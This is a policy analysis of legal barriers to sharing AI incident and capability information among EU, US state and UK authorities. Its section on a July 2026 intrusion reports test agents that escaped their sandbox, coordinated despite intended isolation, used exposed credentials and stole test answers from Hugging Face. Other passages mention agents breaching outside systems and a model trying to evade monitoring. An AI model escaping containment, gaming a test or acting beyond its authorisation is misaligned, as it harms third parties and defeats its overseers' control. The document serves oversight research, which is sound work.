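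Unlike EU banking law, paragraph 1 has no list of permitted recipients. A French authority that sends a trade secret to a Spanish authority with the same duty of confidentiality has arguably kept the secret confidential. However, the paragraph applies "in accordance with Union or national law", so a stricter national secrecy law may prevent the transfer.

Paragraph 2 lets authorities request only data that are "strictly necessary" for assessing the risk of AI systems and using their powers. They must protect the data against cyberattacks and delete them once they no longer need them for the original purpose. These rules leave authorities with less information to share. An authority checking a credit-scoring system could ask how it treats different applicants, but it would struggle to justify asking whether the underlying model can write malicious code, even though the answer might matter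 a great deal to another authority. Deletion also makes it harder to recognise a pattern later, because an AI authority that has closed a case may no longer have the file. Medicines regulators, by contrast, can compare a new report with millions of old ones.

Paragraph 3 covers information that authorities have exchanged in confidence. Before disclosing it, they must consult the national authority that supplied it and the deployer when police, border, immigration or asylum authorities use certain high-risk systems and disclosure would endanger public and national security. The rule is badly worded, and it is unclear whether those conditions apply to the whole duty to consult or only to consulting the deployer. On either reading, the supplying authority cannot veto disclosure, whereas a bank supervisor can under the originator consent rule. The paragraph also excludes sensitive operational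 data about police work from the exchange. When police or immigration authorities develop a system themselves, its technical documents stay on their premises, and only inspectors with security clearance may see them.

Under Article 78(4), the article's first three paragraphs don't limit authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. A Spanish authority therefore can't cite Article 78 as a reason for not notifying the Commission under Article 73. But paragraph 4 creates no new right to share, so an authority that wants to warn somebody must find a right or duty elsewhere, and for some recipients there may be none.

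Paragraph 5 allows the Commission and EU countries to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU when necessary, provided they have a confidentiality arrangement with them that guarantees adequate protection. The 2026 amendments created no such arrangement. Agreeing on one could take years, as it did for the FDA and European authorities. The paragraph's term "regulatory authorities" might also exclude safety institutes.

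Article 78 of the EU AI Act is a fairly low barrier to sharing information between AI authorities within the EU. A court seems unlikely to punish an official for sending another authority the facts it needs for an investigation. But the article contains no duty to warn, so a cautious official could still use it as an excuse not to share. The barrier to sharing with British or American regulators is much higher.

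The amendments added a stricter rule for the AI Office. Article 75a limits the use of information that the AI Office collects with its new investigative powers to "the purpose of this Regulation". If its inspectors found evidence that a developer was close to bankruptcy, a financial supervisor would have difficulty using it. The amendments also protect frank discussion between authorities, because a company under investigation has no right to see correspondence between those authorities and the AI Office.

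### Bodies that protect fundamental rights

Article 77 originally let equality bodies and data protection authorities request documents from firms. Since July 2026, they have instead asked the market surveillance authority, which must provide the information and, where necessary, obtain it from the provider or deployer without undue delay. These bodies and the market surveillance authority must also help each other and exchange the information they need to enforce their respective laws.

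This saves firms from answering several authorities separately, but it makes rights bodies dependent on an intermediary. While the amendments were still a proposal, the EU's data protection bodies asked lawmakers to make clear that the intermediary's role was administrative and to preserve data protection authorities' independence and powers, according to CADE's *EU data protection bodies outline concerns ahead of Parliament debate*. The final text preserves that independence and those powers, so a data protection authority can still question a firm directly under the GDPR. A slow intermediary is a bigger problem for an equality body with weaker powers of its own.

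### The 30-day route to information about a model

When a bank builds on another company's model, the bank and the authority that supervises it may not know how the developer trained the model or what changed in the latest version. The amended Act first tries to address this by requiring the bank and the developer to agree in writing on what information and technical access the bank needs to comply. The amendments added fines for breaking this rule.

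If that fails, the authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request for information about the model. To do so, it must be investigating a high-risk system and be unable to finish without that information, despite having made "all appropriate efforts" to get it. The AI Office must provide the information without delay, and within 30 days at most. The authority must keep it confidential under Article 78.

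The Federal Reserve had no comparable right when it asked London about BCCI. But the AI Office decides which information is relevant, and shares it only to establish whether the high-risk system breaks the Act. An authority with no open investigation cannot use this right to find out whether a new model is dangerous.

A national authority that suspects a breach involving a system only the AI Office may supervise can ask the AI Office, through its country's single point of contact, to look into the matter. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. If it does, it must keep the contact point informed of major developments without disclosing confidential information. The national authority may therefore know that an investigation is under way but not what the AI Office has found.

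### What AI authorities tell the European Central Bank

The ECB does not enforce the AI Act, but it supervises large banks, including the risks in their computer systems. Under Article 74(7), national authorities checking these banks' AI systems "should report, without delay" to the ECB anything of potential interest for its supervision.

The word "should" in Article 74(7) is unusual because the articles of an EU law normally impose duties with "shall", as Article 74 does when it requires annual reports to competition authorities. A court might still find a duty in Article 74(7), since "without delay" would make little sense if the provision were only advice. But an authority that withheld information could argue that it had no duty to share it. The provision also covers only countries in the ECB's system of supervision, so it would not have applied to Danske's home supervisor in Denmark.

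No matching provision requires the ECB to inform AI authorities. In its 13 March opinion on the amendments, then still a proposal, the ECB (2026) said that effective exchange with these authorities was essential, partly because the AI Act and banking law overlap. According to the consultancy iason, the ECB recommended an explicit legal basis for two-way sharing between itself, national bank supervisors and market surveillance authorities. It hoped this would spare banks from reporting the same thing twice.

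Lawmakers did not adopt the recommendation. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites the ECB's opinion in its preamble and stresses the need to avoid overlaps between supervisors, but its amendments do not change Article 74. When the AI authority is also the national bank supervisor, the ECB can send it information about a bank under existing banking rules, but those rules restrict the information's use to banking supervision. An official who reads an ECB report on a bank's faulty software may therefore be unable to rely on it in an AI Act investigation.

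### A credit-scoring system that fails in two countries

In a hypothetical case, a large French bank builds a credit-scoring system on an American developer's general-purpose model. In 2028, the bank starts using the system in France and its Spanish subsidiary starts using it in Spain. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, and since this one is new, the Act applies in full. Both countries have kept their bank supervisors as the AI authorities for banks.

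After a model update, the system starts rejecting people from certain neighbourhoods, many of them from ethnic minorities. The French bank discovers the problem on 1 March.

Because the failure is large and discriminatory, the bank must report it even under the draft guidance's narrow reading. It has until 16 March to tell both the French and the Spanish authorities. If the failure had also occurred in a third member state at the same time, it could have counted as a widespread infringement, which the bank would have had to report within two days.

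The French authority has until 23 March to take appropriate measures, such as making the bank stop using the system. It can do this without understanding the model, but it needs to know what the update changed to judge whether the bank's repair will work. If it gives the developer two weeks from 23 March to explain and gets no useful answer, it can go to the AI Office on 6 April. It should then have the information by 6 May, 66 days after the bank discovered the problem.

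Other transfers depend on who holds the information and why:

| Transfer | Legal position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| French and Spanish authorities to the Commission and equality bodies | Required | Article 73 |
| French and Spanish authorities to each other | Permitted | Article 78 preserves cross-border exchange, and the two can propose a joint investigation |
| AI Office to the French authority, about the model | Required within 30 days | Article 75, if the authority has tried other ways |
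| French authority to the ECB | Expected, perhaps required | Article 74(7) |
| ECB inspection findings to the French authority, for use under the AI Act | Doubtful | Banking law limits the use of the findings, and the AI Act has no gateway in this direction |
| French bank supervisor's older file on the bank to an equality body | Blocked without another legal basis | Banking secrecy law |
| French authority's confidential AI file to a British regulator | Blocked without a confidentiality arrangement | Article 78(5) |

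Only the last of the blocked transfers is due to Article 78. The equality body can obtain the incident report and the system's technical documents because firms and authorities created them under the AI Act. The supervisor's older file might show that inspectors had criticised the bank's lending software two years earlier, but they wrote that file under banking law, whose main disclosure gateways do not mention equality bodies.

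A hospital may be using the same model to decide which patients a doctor should see first. The French authority may warn the medical device authority, but Article 74 does not require it to do so, even though countries must make coordination between such authorities easier. The Commission is more likely to spot the risk to the hospital because it will have received notices from both France and Spain, and its AI Office supervises the model's developer. Whether anyone connects the notices with the hospital will depend on how carefully the notices record the model's name and version.

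The reports would take a different path if the American developer had sold the bank a finished credit-scoring system. The exception for financial institutions covers systems that banks provide themselves, so the AI Office would supervise the developer and receive its incident report. If the developer's legal representative were in Ireland, the AI Office would have to pass the relevant information to the Irish authority, even though the people who were refused loans lived in France and Spain. The French and Spanish authorities would still supervise the banks as deployers of the system. They should hear of the failure directly from the banks, because deployers that identify a serious incident must immediately tell both the provider and the relevant market surveillance authorities.

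## California, New York and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI notified the AI Office in Brussels, but it had no clear duty to tell any authority in the United States, where it is based.

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on reporting such incidents. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk, but the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that the Act covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with revenue above $500 million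 a year have extra duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* reports that the governor's revisions brought the Act closer to California's law and the two now have largely the same scope. They still differ in what the state may do with the reports it receives.

### What California and New York may pass on

Developers in California must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. In New York they will have 72 hours after they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both laws give the developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

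An ordinary incident report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. Large developers must also send each state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries mostly describe the models' capabilities, and they may cover models that nobody outside the company has seen.

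The sharing rules are in section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, and in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026):

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who may receive incident reports | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies" | "Other governmental entities" |
| Who may receive summaries of risk from internal use | The clause does not mention them | The same entities |
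| Risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security | The state must "strongly consider" them | The state "may consider" them |
| If a developer reports under an equivalent federal rule instead | No duty to send the state a copy | The state must get a copy at the same time |

In a California statute, "appropriate state agencies" most naturally means California's own agencies. On that reading, the Office of Emergency Services could send an incident report to the federal government but not to New York or the EU. New York's wording has no geographical limit, so it seems to allow the state to send a report to California, the EU's AI Office or a foreign safety institute.

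Californian officials must "strongly consider" risks such as exposing a developer's trade secrets before they share a report, but they may then share it even if the developer objects. Because the clause names only reasons for caution, an official who would rather not share a report can easily justify withholding it. New York's clause also lists reasons that can favour sharing, including the severity of the incident, continuing risks and the need to coordinate with other agencies. It requires the state to consider sending reports to its attorney general. Neither law requires the state to send a report to anyone, so officials decide, much as they do under the FCA's gateways in British law.

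The difference over internal use may matter most. California's clause lists the documents that the state may transmit, including reports by company whistleblowers. The list omits the summaries, although the clause does not expressly forbid sharing them. Another part of the section restricts access to staff with "a specific need to know". Suppose a developer's summary describes an unreleased model that tried to evade monitoring but did no harm. California would have a warning that federal security agencies would want, but no clear authority to share it. If the same model had injured someone, the state could send the incident report to the federal government, even though the injury happened during internal use.

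Arnold and Llerena (2026) criticise such limits on sharing in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They argue that assessments of internal use may be the most likely source of information relevant to national security, and that a state agency often lacks the expertise and authority to act on it. Rivals and attackers could learn from a summary of these assessments, but the federal government already handles more dangerous secrets.

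### Records laws across state lines

Both states exempt incident reports and internal-use assessments from their public-records laws, so either state can refuse a journalist's request for these documents. The exemptions are much weaker than the professional secrecy that binds bank supervisors, because they let an agency withhold a document without making it a crime to disclose one.

New York also exempts any report that its office sends to another governmental entity, but only from article six of the state's Public Officers Law, which governs public access to the records of New York's own agencies. The exemption protects a report sent to New York's attorney general. If the report goes to an agency in Texas, a request there falls under Texas law, which New York's legislature cannot change. Texas law might have an exemption for trade secrets or security that the agency could use, but New York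 could not guarantee it. A confidentiality agreement would offer limited help, because an agency generally cannot sign away its duties under its state's records law.

A federal agency would apply the federal Freedom of Information Act, which has its own exemption for confidential commercial information. The Trade Secrets Act would also bind the agency's staff, so a developer might have less reason to fear disclosure by a federal agency than by another state.

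Even California might struggle to keep a report it received from New York confidential. Its exemption covers reports that people submit to the Office of Emergency Services under SB 53, and a report that a developer filed in New York does not obviously qualify. However, the developer would usually have to report the same incident to California as well, and that copy would be exempt. The problem is greater for the many states with no such law, which depend entirely on what others send them.

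The public will get only anonymous, aggregated information. According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the state's first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027. New York's follows a year later. Because so few companies develop frontier models, readers may be able to tell which one was involved in a distinctive incident even if it isn't named, which gives both states a reason to say little.

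### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well agents running on its models could carry out complex cyberattacks. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking and placed the agents in an environment without open internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents found a way onto the internet, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and stole them from its systems. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, and on a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

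Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and had begun to reconstruct it by the time OpenAI made contact. OpenAI says its own team also discovered the activity. OpenAI later found that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and said it would notify the owners of affected services directly.

Outsiders learned about the intrusion in stages. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. By 29 July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report with contributions from OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also brought in METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, to assess the agents' behaviour.

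| Who | How they learned of OpenAI's role | Whether AI law required OpenAI to tell them |
|---|---|---|
| The public | OpenAI's announcement on 21 July | No clear duty |
| California | Its officials later said that the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold | No, according to the state |
| New York | The RAISE Act was not yet in force | No |
| The AI Office | OpenAI notified it | Disputed |
| The US Congress | A House subcommittee asked for a briefing on 31 July, after the public announcement | No clear duty |

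It is unclear whether OpenAI told California or any federal agency before its announcement. The letter from the subcommittee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat gives no sign that they had private information (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). It cites only OpenAI's own posts and news stories, including a Reuters report that OpenAI had not noticed the hacking for a week.

### Why California's law did not apply

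Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports the state's view that the intrusion fell below the reporting threshold. Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar but more tentative conclusion in July. They explain that California, New York and Illinois, whose law also starts in 2027, all define a critical safety incident the same way. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody reported such harm from the Hugging Face intrusion.

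The remaining category requires no harm, but an incident must meet three conditions. A model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, it must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and its conduct must show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The agents clearly got around OpenAI's controls, but it is less clear that they deceived anyone. They may have just used every available means to complete the task. A later paper, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026), adds that OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and worked together. This strengthens the case that they subverted OpenAI's controls, though agents can cooperate without deceiving anyone.

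Arnold and Llerena think the second condition was arguably met. OpenAI wanted to see hacking inside a controlled test, and did not design the test to provoke an attack on a real company. They consider catastrophic risk the hardest condition to satisfy, because the intrusion caused limited financial damage and no physical injury. A regulator could reply that a model that can break into one company might break into a more dangerous target. But most improvements in AI capabilities increase risk in that general sense, and the law seems to require something more specific.

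Under the definition, a developer must settle difficult questions before it reports, even though the report is supposed to help the state answer them. The developer may need weeks of investigation to learn whether an agent meant to hide its actions. While it is unsure, it can reasonably decide that it has not yet discovered a critical safety incident, so the 15-day reporting period does not begin.

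Even a compulsory report might have added little. OpenAI had discovered the intrusion by 21 July, so California's deadline would have been 5 August at the latest. By then the public had the 23-page report, and the state's form requires less information than OpenAI had already posted online. Arnold and Llerena list questions that a brief description would not have answered, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, whether anything similar had happened before, and how quickly OpenAI warned the affected companies.

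### The dispute over the EU notice

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to send its notice to the AI Office, so the notice does not clearly show that European law worked where American law did not. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, argue that the Hugging Face intrusion may fall outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident because it caused none of the kinds of harm listed there. The European Commission's guidelines do count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding.

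Herbosch and Hannes Bastians think that this intrusion, at least, was reportable. A company that wants good relations with its regulator will probably follow the guidelines whatever their legal force. The disagreement will matter more when the Commission tries to fine a developer that chose not to report.

The AI Office's other powers do not depend on the answer. They took effect on 2 August 2026, and on 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of the most capable models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include incident reporting. OpenAI was presumably among them, though the requests went to providers generally and may not have been about Hugging Face. The office has also opened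 separate channels for whistleblowers and for firms that build on other companies' models, so it may hear of an incident from someone other than the developer.

According to Fischer and Presta, the EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about the intrusion insufficient and opened an investigation. The Office may therefore learn more about OpenAI's models than California's regulators know. Under the AI Act, it can exchange confidential information with foreign regulators only if they have a confidentiality arrangement. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to pursue such an arrangement, but an agreement with the federal government might not cover state agencies.

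### Missing duties and real barriers

The legal limits on sharing would have mattered if one authority had held important information about the intrusion that another needed, but there is no sign that this happened in July. The companies had the information, and the laws left them largely free to decide whom to tell. Allowing California and New York to share more information with each other would not have changed that.

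AI companies were also slow to disclose other incidents in 2026. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its investigation. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

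California eventually used its ordinary legal powers. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the attorney general demanded information after a series of incidents. *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Holtzclaw, 2026) reports that he sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that its products lacked adequate safeguards. A subpoena can obtain far more information than SB 53's short form. But the state has to know about an incident before it can issue one, and the documents it obtains are not incident reports that it can share under SB 53. Other rules govern with whom it can share them, and officials preparing for a trial may not want to share their evidence.

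The barriers to sharing will matter more as reports accumulate. California's law doesn't say whether internal-use summaries can be shared, and the state already has reason to worry about that gap, since the Hugging Face agents ran partly on a model that existed only inside OpenAI. If a summary had described that model's hacking ability in June, the Office of Emergency Services might have had the most useful warning in the country without clear authority to send it to anyone outside California.

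### Proposals for fuller reports

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the research organisation in September 2026, argues that neither the American nor the European rules reliably bring incidents to light. Outsiders had learned of recent ones from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies that agents had breached. The brief makes seven recommendations:

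- Developers should have to report near misses.
- The rules should cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
- Independent investigators should examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
- Agents should be easier to trace to whoever is responsible for them.
- The law should specify which data developers must preserve.
- Governments should try out safe harbours, which would give developers some legal protection for early and candid reports.
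- Developers should have to plan how to fix failures, regulators should check that they do, and the whole industry should hear the lessons.

Most of these concern creating good information. The last would spread it among developers, while exchange between authorities gets much less attention. That priority makes sense after the Hugging Face intrusion, because authorities cannot exchange reports that nobody has written. The call for traceable agents also fits the case. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but the public did not learn whose agent it was for another five days.

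A duty to report near misses could produce many reports. AI models often misbehave in tests, and a test that reveals a fault may be working as intended. In medicine, regulators can use millions of unproven reports because the reports share a standard format and analysts count them. California's short descriptions would be hard to count this way. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, treats the sorting of incident information as one of the choices that will shape how SB 53 works. It also says that California must make sure enough information on serious incidents reaches the government.

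Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to limit the burden of reporting. A developer could send a simple notice during an emergency and a full report afterwards, and could report less urgent events periodically. Laws could let companies combine and anonymise some reports. They also warn that a company has a reason to assess less if it must report only what its risk assessments find and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments.

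OpenAI published more than any AI law clearly required, and other companies may publish less after seeing the attention it received. Safe harbours address this problem, but protection that is too generous would let a careless company escape the consequences by reporting promptly. Governments could protect the act of reporting by not treating a report as an admission, while still punishing the conduct that caused the incident. The AI Office's reporting template already includes this protection for reports.

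OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed before its models broke into Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In New York, a proposed second RAISE Act would give regulators more authority to scrutinise how companies develop models and would require independent audits (StateScoop, 2026, *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert*).

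New York may be able to get fuller reports without a new law. The New York State Senate's *Section 1429 Rulemaking authority* (2026) lets the office that receives reports write rules to carry out the Act. Those rules may add requirements for information after an incident and for "sharing plans and protocols". California's reporting section lets its Office of Emergency Services write rules only on which federal reports can replace state reports.

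### Narayan's platform for the states

Narayan argues that New York could also share its reports with other states without new legislation, through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. New York is a natural place to start because, as Davis Polk explains, developers there will report incidents to the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers.

The Nationwide Multistate Licensing System (NMLS) best fits this description. State regulators use it to license mortgage lenders, money transmitters and other financial firms. Under a federal law, section 5111 of title 12 of the U.S. Code, information that is confidential under state or federal law stays confidential after someone enters it into the system. Regulators who oversee mortgages or financial services can share the information without ending that protection, and they do not have to release it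 under state public-records laws.

This could solve the problem that New York's own exemption cannot. If New York decided that other states should see an incident report, it would place the report in the system, where a financial regulator in Texas could read it. If a journalist then asked the Texas regulator for the report, the regulator could withhold it under federal law, which overrides the Texas records law.

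The plan depends on several uncertain readings of the law. Section 5111 preserves confidentiality requirements, but the RAISE Act's exemption only permits New York to withhold incident reports and does not clearly require secrecy. A court might therefore find no requirement to preserve, though New York could perhaps use its rulemaking power to impose one. A court might also doubt that Congress meant to protect reports about AI agents when it wrote rules for a mortgage licensing system in 2008, although the words "any information or material" are broad.

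The federal law also protects sharing only among officials who oversee mortgages or financial services. California's Office of Emergency Services, which handles AI incidents, is not a financial regulator. California's financial regulator could read New York's report, but might lose the federal protection by passing it to that office. Reports would therefore reach lending experts who may know nothing about AI agents.

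New York's own arrangements could cause a similar problem. According to Bot Mutiny, a new state body, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust, opened the registration portal for AI developers on 10 November. If that office holds the reports and does not count as a financial regulator, it may need the Department of Financial Services to share them on its behalf.

It is also risky to put a detailed account of what an unreleased model can do in a licensing system with users in every state. New York could use the system for incident reports and send internal-use summaries to a few federal recipients instead. California might also receive more than it sends, because SB 53 does not clearly allow it to share its reports with other states. No platform would have carried a compulsory state report on the Hugging Face intrusion, because California did not require one and New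 York's law had not yet taken effect.

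## Who learned what Claude Mythos could do

On 7 April 2026, the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model it considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic said the model could find security flaws in software better than most people could, and feared it would make large cyberattacks more likely. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that 12 American technology companies and 40 other organisations received access under a programme called Project Glasswing.

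The model had not yet harmed anyone, so there was no incident to report. But any supervisor of banks, hospitals or power grids had reason to learn what it could do.

### What the British institute found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had access to the model and published its test results within a week of the announcement. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, the model had to break into systems to retrieve hidden pieces of text. It succeeded in 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

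The second kind of test simulated a whole attack. Taking over "The Last Ones", a simulated company network, requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is only weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

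In May, AISI tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions were equally good at The Last Ones, the newer one would get six or more of their nine combined successes by chance about 18% of the time. The success at Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress.

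Even the April result should worry a bank supervisor. An attacker with a 30% chance of success on each attempt who could try five times unnoticed would get in at least once about 83% of the time. However, AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and a real bank might notice the first failed attempt. A bank supervisor would most want to know whether the model would beat a well-defended system, and AISI said it could not tell.

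### Who had the model and who had only the results

Access to the model and to private briefings varied widely between April and September:

| Authority | What it had | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Mythos Preview in April, a newer version in May and Mythos 5 by July, but not Mythos 5.1 before its release | Anthropic's decision, which it has not explained |
| US agencies | Mythos 5.1, for at least some testing bodies | Possibly poor coordination between agencies |
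| Germany's cybersecurity agency (BSI) | A briefing from Anthropic in April, but no model | Anthropic's choice |
| The EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA) | Mythos 5 from September, but not Mythos 5.1 | Months of talks |
| AI Office | Regular talks with Anthropic, which may or may not have covered Mythos | Anthropic's choice, and doubt about whether the AI Act applied |
| Bank of England and Financial Stability Board | AISI's published results, and no confirmed briefing | Unclear for the authorities themselves, US government permission for British banks |
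| European Central Bank | AISI's published results, and no confirmed briefing | Unclear |

The European entries for April come from Politico, which spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies. Only the German agency confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos. Its head, Claudia Plattner, said the talks had given it meaningful insight into how the model worked. The European Commission did not say whether its AI Office had access.

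Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the EU AI Act, told Politico that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not put the model on the market. That reading is debatable, because EU guidelines treat even a developer's internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a service in the EU or affects people's rights there. The question had limited practical effect in April, because the AI Office could not use its investigative powers until August.

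The Decoder gives a more practical explanation. AISI had more than 100 technical staff, £100 million of public money and a record of testing at least 16 models. The AI Office had more than 125 staff, but was struggling to fill important posts and could not match private-sector salaries. A developer gets much more from a skilled tester, such as a list of faults to fix, than from an office that cannot yet run the tests, and a new legal gateway would not have changed that.

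In late May, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international standard-setter, complained to Bloomberg TV that British banks still could not use Mythos to check their own systems. He said Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis, but access was "somewhat caught up in the process with the US administration", according to iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*.

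Bailey was asking for a tool for banks, which need the model itself to find their own weaknesses. As a supervisor, the Bank of England mainly needs to know how urgent the danger is and which banks are badly prepared. AISI's published results helped it judge the urgency. The Bank may also have had a private briefing from AISI, since both are part of the UK public sector, but neither has confirmed one.

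In June the United States imposed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and a related model, which cut off foreign users. By mid-July Anthropic had begun to supply Mythos 5 abroad, while coordinating with the American government on who would get it. *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*, a Reuters report by Seers, found that the few banks in Britain with access were mainly the local operations of American lenders. Large British banks had no date for getting access. The delay came from export control law rather than a secrecy statute.

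### Mythos 5.1 and the American review

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* and IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) both relied on the Financial Times, so neither independently confirms its report. The newspaper reported that comparable American organisations did get access and that British officials feared a wider turn to protectionism.

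The British government did not deny the report. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told IT Pro that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of its release. AISI had also tested Mythos 5 that summer. AISI (2026) describes an incident during those tests in July.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from British testers until American authorities had examined them. A senior official called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

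Such a policy might explain what happened to Mythos 5.1, but there is no public evidence that officials made the same request for that model. This explanation would also have to account for AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra. American testers may have already finished testing Astra, or officials may have applied the policy unevenly.

A developer could legally refuse a request of this kind, but Anthropic had less freedom to do so because the same government had restricted its exports in June. The administration then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that developers could again give AISI early access.

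American agencies may not have kept one another informed either. In July, *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) described an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies. An agency that had tested Mythos may therefore have known far more about it than the one that supervises American banks.

Secrecy law had no visible effect on who learned what Claude Mythos could do. AISI published its main findings in April, and in September it had no Mythos 5.1 results to share.

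### What a safety institute may pass on

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that AISI cannot compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. What AISI may tell others therefore depends more on its agreements with developers than on any statute. Developers and institutes generally do not publish these agreements, so outsiders cannot check whether the terms allow an institute to warn a bank supervisor.

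Suppose AISI tests an unreleased model and finds that it can break into payment software used by banks in several countries. Who decides whether the Bank of England hears about it depends on what protects the finding:

- If the agreement bars all disclosure, the developer decides, and has to consent.
- If the agreement allows sharing within government, AISI decides. The wording matters, because the Bank of England is a public authority but not a ministry.
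- If the government has classified the finding, the government decides.

Sending the finding abroad is harder. A clause about sharing within the British government is unlikely to cover a foreign institute or the European Central Bank, so AISI would probably have to ask the developer for permission again. If the finding came from a joint test with the American institute, AISI might need that institute's agreement too. If the Bank of England received the finding for its supervisory work, section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act would probably apply from then on, adding a criminal prohibition on disclosure to the restrictions in the contract.

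The American institute starts under stricter rules because the Trade Secrets Act already applies to federal staff. They could usually share a developer's information if the developer consented.

AISI could avoid some of these difficulties by sharing only its conclusion. It could tell the Bank of England that models will soon be able to exploit a certain type of software, without describing the model or the test. The Bank could then press banks to install security updates sooner. But the Bank could not judge for itself how strong the evidence was, and a bank facing an expensive repair would probably ask about that evidence.

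### Thurnherr's scheme and the Oxford proposals

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025), written before Mythos existed, considers what the British and American institutes should share with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of such bodies from several countries. Under its approach, if information would be useful to other members, the institute holding it asks whether it contains sensitive or proprietary material and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or increase national security risks.

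If both answers are no, the institute shares the information with the network. If either is yes, it withholds the information for now, though it may still tell a trusted ally. In the remaining cases, where at least one answer is unclear, it decides case by case. Thurnherr sorts the main kinds of information as follows:

| Decision | Information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons on running an institute, standards for evaluations and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
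| Judge case by case | Early research, risk estimates and forecasts, detailed test methods, test results once the model is in use |
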